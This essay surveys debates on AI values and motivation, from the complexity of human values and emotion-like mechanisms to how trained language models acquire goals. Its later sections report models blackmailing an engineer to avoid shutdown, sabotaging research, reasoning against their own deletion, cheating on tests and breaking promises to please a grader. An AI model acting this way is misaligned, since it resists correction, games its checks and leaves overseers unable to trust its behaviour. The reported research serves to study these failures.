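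Happiness is also hard to define. If people asked an AI for worthwhile happiness, it might first suggest vast numbers of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a perfect illusion. Each time, people would have to add a requirement that did not follow from their earlier ones, such as that their friends should be real.

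Arbital contrasts this with finding out facts, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. A system that learns to answer many kinds of factual question will probably do well on new kinds too, but there is no such reason to expect good behaviour to carry over to unfamiliar moral problems. MIRI's essay likewise argues that training can correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing in the world similarly corrects wrong values. According to the essay, general intelligence comes from a relatively simple core structure, but good values have no such core.

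The argument that values have no short description is weaker than the examples. Arbital notes that most long strings of data cannot be compressed much. But most strings are random, whereas human values come from genes and experience, so they may contain regularities that allow a shorter description. Any innate part must also fit in the genome's 750 megabytes, along with everything else the genome encodes. A description within that limit could still be much too long to write by hand, which is enough to cause a practical problem.

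In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited from human morals reliably and in detail. Arbital describes an AI that understands everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. Such an AI might have 95 percent of the definition right and achieve none of the value. Leaving out consciousness would certainly have that result, but some omissions would do less harm, since a world whose designers forgot about adventure would be duller but still well worth living in.

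Language models have changed this debate by learning a great deal about human values from text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. On this view, AI must learn human values because they are complex, but their complexity doesn't show that alignment is hard. Researchers at MIRI have replied that they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Barnett agrees that understanding is not caring, but says MIRI had also expected it to be hard to specify which outcomes are good.

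He is right that this part has turned out easier than MIRI suggested, at least for everyday judgements. A short program can learn a long description of human values, so the description does not have to be written into it.

### Pointing to values instead of listing them

In 2004 Yudkowsky had already proposed that, instead of writing the list, programmers give the AI a procedure for working out what people would want, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

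He explains extrapolated volition with a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI would apply the same idea to everyone, and to much harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In another example, Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. His extrapolated volition would not include the murder.

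The AI would act on wishes that many people's extrapolated selves shared, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. When it could not predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open. Yudkowsky intended the procedure only as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace, so the programmers would not have to answer every moral question correctly on the first attempt.

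He admitted that it might go badly wrong. If 80 percent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected at least three of any ten rights he chose to be mistakes.

Others doubt that people's wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours working with many people and organisations that pursue different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) points out that idealised people might approve of some well-meant deception. It proposes a fixed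 minimum of honesty, accuracy, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish could override. This minimum is short enough to write down because it leaves open most of what people value.

An instruction to find out what people would want is also much shorter than a list of everything they would want. But only a capable AI could follow it, and Yudkowsky thought writing the procedure as ordinary software would be hopeless. According to Arbital, nobody knows a simple rule that turns observations of people into their true values, and MIRI's essay calls the approach far out of reach for a first attempt.

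The AI would also need a detailed model of human minds, perhaps based on complete readouts of people's brains. Even if it had no emotions itself, it would need to understand love, fear and shame to predict what people would want.

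## The case that a mind needs emotion-like mechanisms

Yudkowsky's AI can reason about its broken toe only after something draws its attention to the injury, and it must finish reasoning while there is still time to act. Several researchers have concluded that a mind with limited time and computing power cannot rely on explicit goals alone.

### Emotion as an interruption

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave an early version of this argument. Critics had complained that programs meant to imitate human thought pursued a single goal and had nothing like emotions. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Simon tried to show how such a program could have emotions and many goals.

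Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at once, so a mind has to work through most tasks one step at a time. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, for example, a person alternates between a routine for walking one block and a routine for crossing an intersection until they arrive. Each routine also needs a way to stop, which may be when the goal is achieved, a result is good enough, time runs out, or every available method has failed. Simon called the last two impatience and discouragement, though a program can implement them with just a timer and a list of methods to try.

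Simon thought a mind could have many goals without needing emotion. It can put them in a queue, as a person does who finishes a letter and then eats. It can also judge one action by several standards at once, like Simon's gentleman, who wants his dinner legally bought, properly cooked and served while he is wearing a dinner jacket. But a queue fails when a goal has a deadline, such as escaping a house fire that starts before the letter is finished.

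Such a mind therefore needs what Simon called an interrupt system. This system must keep checking for urgent events while other work continues, and be able to suspend that work. A loud noise, a bodily need or a worrying memory can trigger it. For hunger and thirst, Simon suggested a level that rises with time and interrupts when it passes a threshold. The level rises faster for whichever the body can store less of, food or water. He thought this system accounted for much of what people call emotion.

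The theory explains several familiar facts. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled rider can do both and stays calm. Dealing with other people tends to be emotional because they are among the most unpredictable things anyone faces. An alarm that never stops can prevent the response it is meant to trigger, as happens in a panic.

Simon's argument is strong, but an interrupt system can be very simple. When someone presses a key on an ordinary computer, the processor suspends its current task, handles the key press and then resumes. The hard part is deciding which events deserve an interruption. Suppose a robot detects a thousand changes a second and needs a second to reason about each. It can reason about only one change in every thousand, and it cannot use reasoning to choose which one. Faster chips would let it reason about more of them,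 but as long as reasoning takes much longer than noticing, it needs a quick, fallible way to select changes first.

### Robots with many motives

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) develops the idea for a mind with many motives, some of which appear without warning. In this account, certain mechanisms generate new motives in response to events. When something fulfils or violates a motive, or the mind imagines that it has, this can disturb what the mind is doing to serve other motives. Emotions involve such disturbances.

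In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) designed a simulated nursery for studying such a mind. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of battery or become ill. If too many share one area, they start hitting each other. The nursemaid cannot move, so it sends instructions to simple robot nannies. It receives more reports of trouble than it can think about.

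Each new goal gets an "insistence" score, a rough, quick estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter holds back the less insistent goals so that the nursemaid can finish a plan. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and the filter is set at 6. The goal of recharging a baby with a half-empty battery scores 3 and has to wait, while the goal of saving a baby rolling towards a ditch scores 9 and interrupts the plan. If the filter were set at 1, the nursemaid would be interrupted too often to complete any plan, and at 10 it would keep planning even when a baby was about to fall into a ditch.

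Because the score has to be calculated quickly, it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose no nanny can reach the ditch in time. The goal of saving that baby might still score 9 and keep interrupting the plans for the others, much as a person may be unable to stop thinking about an accident that nobody can now prevent.

Sloman has repeatedly denied that robots need emotions, although the title of the 1981 paper suggests they do. In *Emotions* (1990), a post to an online discussion group, Sloman explained that an intelligent agent with limited resources needs mechanisms that happen to be able to produce emotional states. The agent doesn't need the states themselves, just as nobody needs the false alarms that burnt toast triggers in a smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect every real fire. To feel an emotion, the agent would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself.

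*What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) argues that the word "emotion" causes much of the disagreement about emotions. If the word covers all goals and preferences, an intelligent agent needs emotions, because it could not choose anything without preferences. If the word means one process disrupting another, emotions often get in the way of sensible decisions. Sloman's argument therefore supports building the alarm, which redirects attention before any reasoning takes place, but gives no reason to build in panic as well.

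The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues, in a passage quoted by MindBlog (2017), that emotion and motivation should influence every component of an intelligent robot, and that adding them as a separate part would not be enough. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) argues that his examples are unconvincing. In one, a car breaks down in the desert. A sense of urgency makes a person look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. But an AI that knew how much water its passengers had left could work out that a proper repair would take too long. It would need to account for the deadline, which is a much weaker requirement than Pessoa's.

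### Patients who reason well and choose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his case on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobes, near the midline of the brain. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients who did well on intelligence tests but managed their own lives disastrously. One spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

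Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice to the unpleasant bodily state that followed. The next time the person considers something similar, the bodily state returns in a weaker form and acts as a warning. The person can then reject most bad options early and reason about only the few that remain. Without such markers, a person could compare options endlessly, even for a simple choice.

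His group tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins them some money, but some cards also lose them money. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
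| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients. The researchers measured tiny changes in sweating, and paused the game after 20 cards and then every ten cards to ask the players what they thought was happening. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before taking a card from deck A or B. They also began to favour the good decks before they could say that anything was wrong with the others. By about card 50 they all had a hunch, and by card 80 seven of the ten could explain the game, while the other three never could but still chose well.

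None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them correctly worked out which decks were bad and went on choosing from them anyway.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players in 2004 but asked more precise questions, because people may not mention a suspicion when simply asked what they know. Players rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one. Those who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and their answers were often better than their play. The task therefore gave no good evidence that an unconscious bodily signal guides people before they know which decks are better.

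Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis did not require the signals to be unconscious, and they pointed again to the patients who understood the game and still lost. This was a fair reply, but Maia and McClelland had a different explanation for those patients. Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much and their heavy losses come later. A player who has trouble giving up a choice that used to pay will therefore do badly, with or without bodily signals. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by reordering the cards so that the bad decks produced losses from the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people.

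Some evidence also counts against the bodily part of the hypothesis. People with spinal cord injuries, whose brains receive much less information from their bodies, have played normally. Damasio allows for this by supposing the brain can imitate a bodily reaction without involving the body. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. It also means an engineer could leave out the body and keep only a stored warning.

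Sloman thinks Damasio's main inference, that decision-making requires emotion, is wrong. Damage to the frontal lobes may impair both emotion and decision-making because both depend on the same machinery. Similarly, a dead car battery stops both the radio and the headlights, even though the headlights don't depend on the radio.

The patients show that people can know which option is better and still not choose it. In people, something must connect the knowledge to the choice, and that connection may well involve emotion. An explicit goal system has the connection built in, because it always takes the action with the highest expected value. So the patients are better evidence about how human brains are arranged than about what a designed mind would need.

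### Storing a verdict instead of working it out

Damasio's stored warnings resemble value functions, which AI researchers had already built. A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or action leads to, so a system with a good one does not have to work through every plan to its end.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, trains such a function by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it:

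V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward received on the way there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects.

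For example, suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60 percent, and one move later at only 30 percent. There has been no reward yet, so if γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.60 to 0.57. The program learns before the game ends. This also helps with the ten-step plan, where it is hard to tell from a failure which step went wrong. If the system has already learned that a wet fuse rarely lights, its estimate drops as soon as the fuse gets wet, and the system assigns the blame to that step.

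Animal brains seem to do something similar. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that certain monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave much like the error in this formula. At first they fire when the monkey receives a drop of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and they pause if the juice does not come.

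The cost of relying on stored values shows up clearly in a new version of the thunder example, in which Yudkowsky's AI gave up flashing its monitor after two failures. Suppose that instead of hypotheses about lightning, the AI has only one stored number for flashing. It starts at 75.19, which is the original expected value of 76.19 minus the cost of 1 for the flash. Each failure returns −1, nothing of value follows, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one failure the stored value is:

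75.19 + 0.1 × (−1 − 75.19) = 67.57

| Failed flashes | Stored value of flashing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.19 |
| 1 | 67.57 |
| 2 | 60.71 |
| 10 | 25.57 |
| 20 | 8.26 |
| 34 | 1.12 |
| 35 | 0.91 |

Doing nothing is still worth 0.95, so the AI stops only after 35 failures.

A learning rate of 0.9 would make it stop after two, but it would also overreact to bad luck. An action that returns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 50 on average. At a learning rate of 0.9, a single failure would cut its stored value from 50 to 5, and the AI would abandon it for anything worth 6. At 0.1, the value would fall only to 45. The AI that reasons about causes can be quick without overreacting, because it knows that a flash that causes noises should almost never fail to produce one.

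In return, the AI with the stored number doesn't need a theory of storms. It makes each decision with one lookup, without having to come up with hypotheses, which was the demanding part of explicit reasoning. That is a great advantage when nobody understands the situation or there is no time to think.

A stored value also doesn't record why an action was good. If the AI's owner goes to bed and a loud noise becomes undesirable, an AI that reasons from its goals can stop flashing at once, while one that relies on the stored value has to learn the change from experience. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams found the same mistake in rats. He trained them to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 carried on much as before. Animals apparently use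 both methods, and come to rely on the stored value once an action is well practised.

### Sutskever's comparison

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested that evolution might have built emotions into people's value function, and that they help make a person a workable agent. He based this on a man he had read about who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

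Sutskever explained how a value function could help a model that is working on a hard problem. In the simplest kind of training with reward, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback on its answer. With a value function, it could recognise after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless and learn at that point not to choose it again. Sutskever also suggested that emotions are useful because they are fairly simple, and simple mechanisms work in a wide range of situations. They can still fail in new ones, as hunger does for people surrounded by cheap food.

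Sutskever said that machine learning had no very good equivalent of emotions, because value functions did not then play a prominent part in training models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had trained its R1 model to reason without a learned value function, by scoring several attempts at each problem and comparing the scores. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but he said that anything a system could do with one it could also do without one, only more slowly.

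Emotions also do more than a value function. Fear makes a dark street seem like a bad choice, sharpens hearing, brings back memories of danger and makes the walk hard to forget. A value function supplies only the first of these effects. To get the rest, a designer would need something like Simon's interrupts and a way to adjust how much the system learns from each event.

### Byrnes on innate drives

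A value function predicts reward, so something else has to determine what counts as reward. Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how the brain might do this in the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that about 96 percent of the human brain by volume learns its content from scratch. The remaining 4 percent, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering system, which contains innate drives such as hunger, fear of heights and the wish for other people's approval.

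Genes cannot directly tie these drives to things a person learns about. A student may dread failing an exam, but genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent exams. Byrnes proposes that the steering system has crude senses of its own. It can detect something rushing towards the face, for instance, and make the person flinch. Other circuits then learn to predict these reactions from whatever the person is seeing or thinking. If a dog bites a child at a particular gate, the circuits learn to predict the fright when the child sees the gate, and later when the child merely thinks of going there. The steering system can then discourage the thought without having a concept of a gate.

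This would let a short list of fixed drives guide a mind with any number of learned concepts. It would also do roughly what Damasio needed his markers to do, since a learned prediction of a bad reaction removes an option early. But much of the theory is still conjecture, especially the part about social drives, where Byrnes says the details are unknown.

Byrnes expects that an AGI would need something like curiosity to become capable, but not compassion or pride. Its makers could just as easily give it a drive to increase a bank balance. This worries him because he thinks people's innate social drives are a large part of why they care about one another. An engineer who kept only the drives needed for capability might build a very intelligent machine that doesn't care about anyone.

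Yudkowsky's case for curiosity as a subgoal relied on programmers telling the AI that exploring is useful. A system that has learned almost nothing cannot understand such advice, so it would need a built-in tendency to explore, at least until it knew enough to understand why it should. AIXI doesn't need this tendency, but only because it has unlimited computing power.

### Objections to a single supergoal

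Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was developing a system called Novamente, doubted that one supergoal could safely govern a mind that rewrites itself. Novamente's goals formed a network with no fixed top goal. In *Novamente goal system* (2002), Goertzel wrote that he could imitate Yudkowsky's single-supergoal arrangement by keeping the Friendliness goal constantly active and encouraging the system to treat other goals as means to it, but he did not expect the arrangement to last.

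Goertzel imagined an AI that makes a small mistake while modifying itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It then uses that judgement to plan its next modification, and the errors may build up. If each rewrite preserved 99.9 percent of the goal's original meaning and the losses compounded, only about 37 percent would remain after a thousand rewrites. Telling the AI never to change its concept of Friendliness would not solve the problem, because a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. The word "harm" can stay the same in a rule while the AI's ideas about people, injury and consent change. Goertzel thought regular contact with friendly people might be the only remedy, since people who talk to one another tend to keep their concepts similar.

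In a longer essay two months later, Goertzel (2002) added that "be good to humans" is too specific to be a mind's highest value. He believed that complex minds naturally organise themselves with their most abstract ideas in control, and that a self-modifying AI would soon rearrange its values to match. A broad value such as respect for life would be more likely to survive. Goertzel admitted that this argument rested largely on intuition. His essay also brings out a drawback of his remedy, which is that an AI that values life in general might see human life as one special case among many, with much the same standing that cows have for us.

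The worry about drift is serious, and Yudkowsky later came to share it. But it is not an argument for emotions, because an AI could just as easily alter its emotions by mistake.

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) proposed giving a seed AI moral emotions it could not modify. He argued that people can talk themselves into almost anything, but that guilt or shame, which they cannot simply switch off, usually stops them. He wanted a designed mind to have similar feelings that could overrule its calculations, including one that would keep it from ever wanting to be without equals. He thought a single top-level goal would work only if it never contradicted itself and could not be replaced by accident or malice.

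Waser's best evidence comes from Lenat's Eurisko, which gave its rules of thumb higher scores when they contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule soon reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a promising discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the code where they could not modify it.

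This is a good reason to protect whatever does the scoring, but a weaker reason to build emotions, because Lenat's solution was ordinary protected code. Yudkowsky's fixed rule against attacking people would do much of what Waser wanted from guilt. A clever enough AI might also get round either kind of protection by building a second AI without it. Yudkowsky wrote that sealing off the goal system would not work in the long term, and he wanted an AI that would choose to keep its goals. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, think that an alien mind would eventually discard any values people had inserted. They would prefer to build social beings with a nature like ours. That might help, but they concede that a human-like nature does not guarantee good behaviour.

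### Required, economical or derivable

A limited mind needs a way to select what to think about before it thinks. Simon's argument for this applies to any machine that can notice more than it can reason about, and it doesn't depend on evidence from brain damage or card games. A learner that starts with almost no knowledge also needs a built-in signal or tendency to get it started, because it cannot yet reason about what is worth learning.

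Value functions are different, because a system could in principle work out the consequences of each action afresh. In the thunder example, it corrects its mistake far sooner by doing so. Stored values become worthwhile when the reasoning would take too long or nobody knows the causes, as often happens in ordinary life. The strongest designs often combine the two, as AlphaGo Zero did by using both search and a learned prediction of the game's result.

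Yudkowsky could accept most of this and reply that a mind able to reason from its goals would work out which shortcuts it needs, as people do when they install a smoke alarm or make a rule never to reply to an email while angry. This is a good reply for a mind that already reasons well. But an alarm that an AI designs for itself is still an emotion-like mechanism, because once it is running it operates without any reasoning from the AI's goals. The AI also needs cruder mechanisms before it can design better ones, so its makers have to supply those or train the system until it acquires them.

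Emotion-like mechanisms add little to the length of a design. An interrupt or a temporal-difference rule takes a few lines of code, and a system can learn most of what should trigger it. A machine would need the long list of human drives only if people wanted it to care about what they care about, which concerns its values more than its intelligence.

The remaining dispute is whether the AI should be able to switch these mechanisms off. Someone with a fear of flying usually cannot get rid of it by reading accident statistics. Yudkowsky's AI could drop such a fear as soon as it saw that the fear did not serve its goals. This would be an improvement if its goals were good, but if they were not, a fear it could not remove might be the only thing stopping it from pursuing them.

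## Goals and emotion-like states in trained neural networks

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design could drop a useless fear because it could check the fear against a record of its goals. Programmers could read that record too, so if the AI valued punctual trains too highly, they could find the entry and lower its number. A trained neural network has billions of unlabelled parameters instead of such a record, and its makers cannot read from them what goals it has, or whether it has any.

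### Reward and what it leaves behind

Developers choose the reward, but it only reinforces attempts that score well. Very different aims can produce the same attempts and so earn the same reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have noticed this during training, because running right always earned the reward.

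Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analyses the more realistic case of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Suppose the agent always writes good programs. It might be trying to help the user, pass the tests or get a high score, or it might have many habits that happen to work well together. All of these earn the same reward, so which one the agent ends up with depends partly on what the network was inclined to do before this training.

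The word "goal" may not suit much of what training produces. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to talk about computations inside an AI that influence its actions, each of which may operate only in certain situations. For example, a cleaning robot might grab anything in the middle of its view that looks like litter. It would keep a street tidy without representing a tidy street as desirable, so it would not look for other ways to achieve one, such as asking the council for another bin.

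### Constitutions and model specifications

The closest thing to a written supergoal in today's AI is a document that describes how a model should behave. According to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has about 20,000 words on values, character and ethics. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

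These documents affect a model mainly through training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that Anthropic uses its constitution. The model first learns to predict articles and stories that discuss the constitution or show an AI following it. It then learns from example conversations in which an assistant answers difficult questions as the constitution recommends. Finally, it practises in many artificial situations and receives reward for behaving well.

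Training leaves behind a changed set of parameters. An AI with an explicit goal system would act differently as soon as someone edited its supergoal. But if Anthropic rewrote a paragraph of the constitution, a model that had already finished training would behave as before unless someone showed it the new text.

The reward may also conflict with the constitution. A constitution can call for honesty while a badly written coding test rewards a program that only appears to work. Kutasov and colleagues say developers still need a way to make sure rewards are consistent with the constitution.

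### Teaching conduct and teaching reasons

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues traced this behavior in Claude mostly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In their account, when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

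They then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which offered chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
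| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most impressive because the model learned from conversations about other people's problems and then behaved better when it faced a problem itself. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten every answer to match the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

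Training a model on dilemmas like those used to test it can hide a problem instead of solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit of such documents lasted through further training with reward. But the trained models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. A model can evidently learn what a character is like without fully adopting that character. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

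Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons given for a model's preferences affect what it learns. They gave one copy of a model documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and gave another copy documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then trained both copies on identical examples of these preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. The first copy went on to favour pro-American policies, while the second preferred affordable art and fashion. The documents must therefore have determined what each copy learned from the examples.

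The same method reduced harmful behaviour in shutdown dilemmas from 54 to 7 percent in one open model and from 68 to 5 percent in another, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. Models that had learned only rules sometimes interpreted them in their own favour, for example by arguing that deleting the model would be an irreversible action, which a rule required it to prevent. Li and colleagues have not tested whether the improvement persists after training with reward.

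OpenAI has had some success without such documents. Its researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations into ordinary training and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and concern for people's wellbeing. The Decoder reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on unrelated tasks. OpenAI compared the model with others trained with the same amount of computing power, so extra training does not explain the result.

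These are good results, but they come from methods that the researchers selected because they worked. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training carries over to very different situations, but much of it does not, and developers usually have to train the model to find out. Programmers of an explicit goal system would know what goal they had entered without running such an experiment.

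### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically if the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, always rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two goals by changing what the model had learned about the grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompted statement as a test. They also deliberately gave the graders and leaders conflicting preferences. A model taught only that graders like a certain style of code might have used that style because it assumed users liked it too.

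The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. Neither had received safety training. Both versions had to promise a supervisor that they would not use a certain tool, and then do a coding task that was impossible without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward finishing | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward honesty | Difference |
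|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 was honest or not depending almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader, even though the developer wanted the opposite each time. The same change appeared in harmless choices of programming style. During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

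The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leaders respectively, and on short programming tasks the method identified whom each model favoured. On one question of style, a model that Redwood had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader by a margin of 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

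This is strong evidence that reward can teach a model to care about its grader, but it does not show that reward always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after its training with reward. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or something about o3's training may have been unusual. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because OpenAI has not released the o3 versions.

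The method also cannot tell a supergoal from a subgoal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model might pursue a high score for its own sake or only because a low one would lead developers to change it. The two would look the same during training. The difference would show once the grader could no longer affect any outcome the model was pursuing, because a model of the second kind would then have no further reason to behave well.

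A model's apparent aims can also vary with the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated enthusiastically on tests. It was no worse than ordinary Claude at refusing to help with a terrorist plot, unless researchers told it that a grader would score its answer. In earlier research, training had a much wider effect. A model trained only to write insecure code recommended expired medicines to a bored user and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. No theory reliably predicts whether the effects of such training will be narrow or wide.

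### Why some habits spread

Researchers have begun to build such a theory with mathematics from evolutionary biology. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming problem and starts 20 of them with a cheerful remark. Fifteen of the cheerful attempts pass the tests, and so do 40 of the other 80. If training made the model imitate its 55 successes, about 27 percent of its next attempts would be cheerful, although no one had rewarded cheerfulness. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

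change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here s is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. Cov, the covariance, measures how much the trait and the weight vary together. In the example it is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.04, and dividing by the average weight of 0.55 gives a rise of about 7 percentage points.

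*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on an artificial model small enough for exact calculation. The researchers kept the reward fixed and varied how common a trait was at first and how strongly it correlated with good answers. Traits spread if they correlated with good answers and declined if they correlated with bad ones, and the equation closely matched both changes.

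A related equation works on full training runs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), average reward R rises at this rate:

dR/dt = κησ<sub>R</sub>

The symbol σ<sub>R</sub> is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem, and κη is a constant that the developers fitted on a single run. If every attempt scores the same, the model has nothing to imitate and stops improving. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A similar equation for behaviour used measurements taken before training to predict correctly whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different rewards.

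In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood offer a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that when computing power is fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what earns reward.

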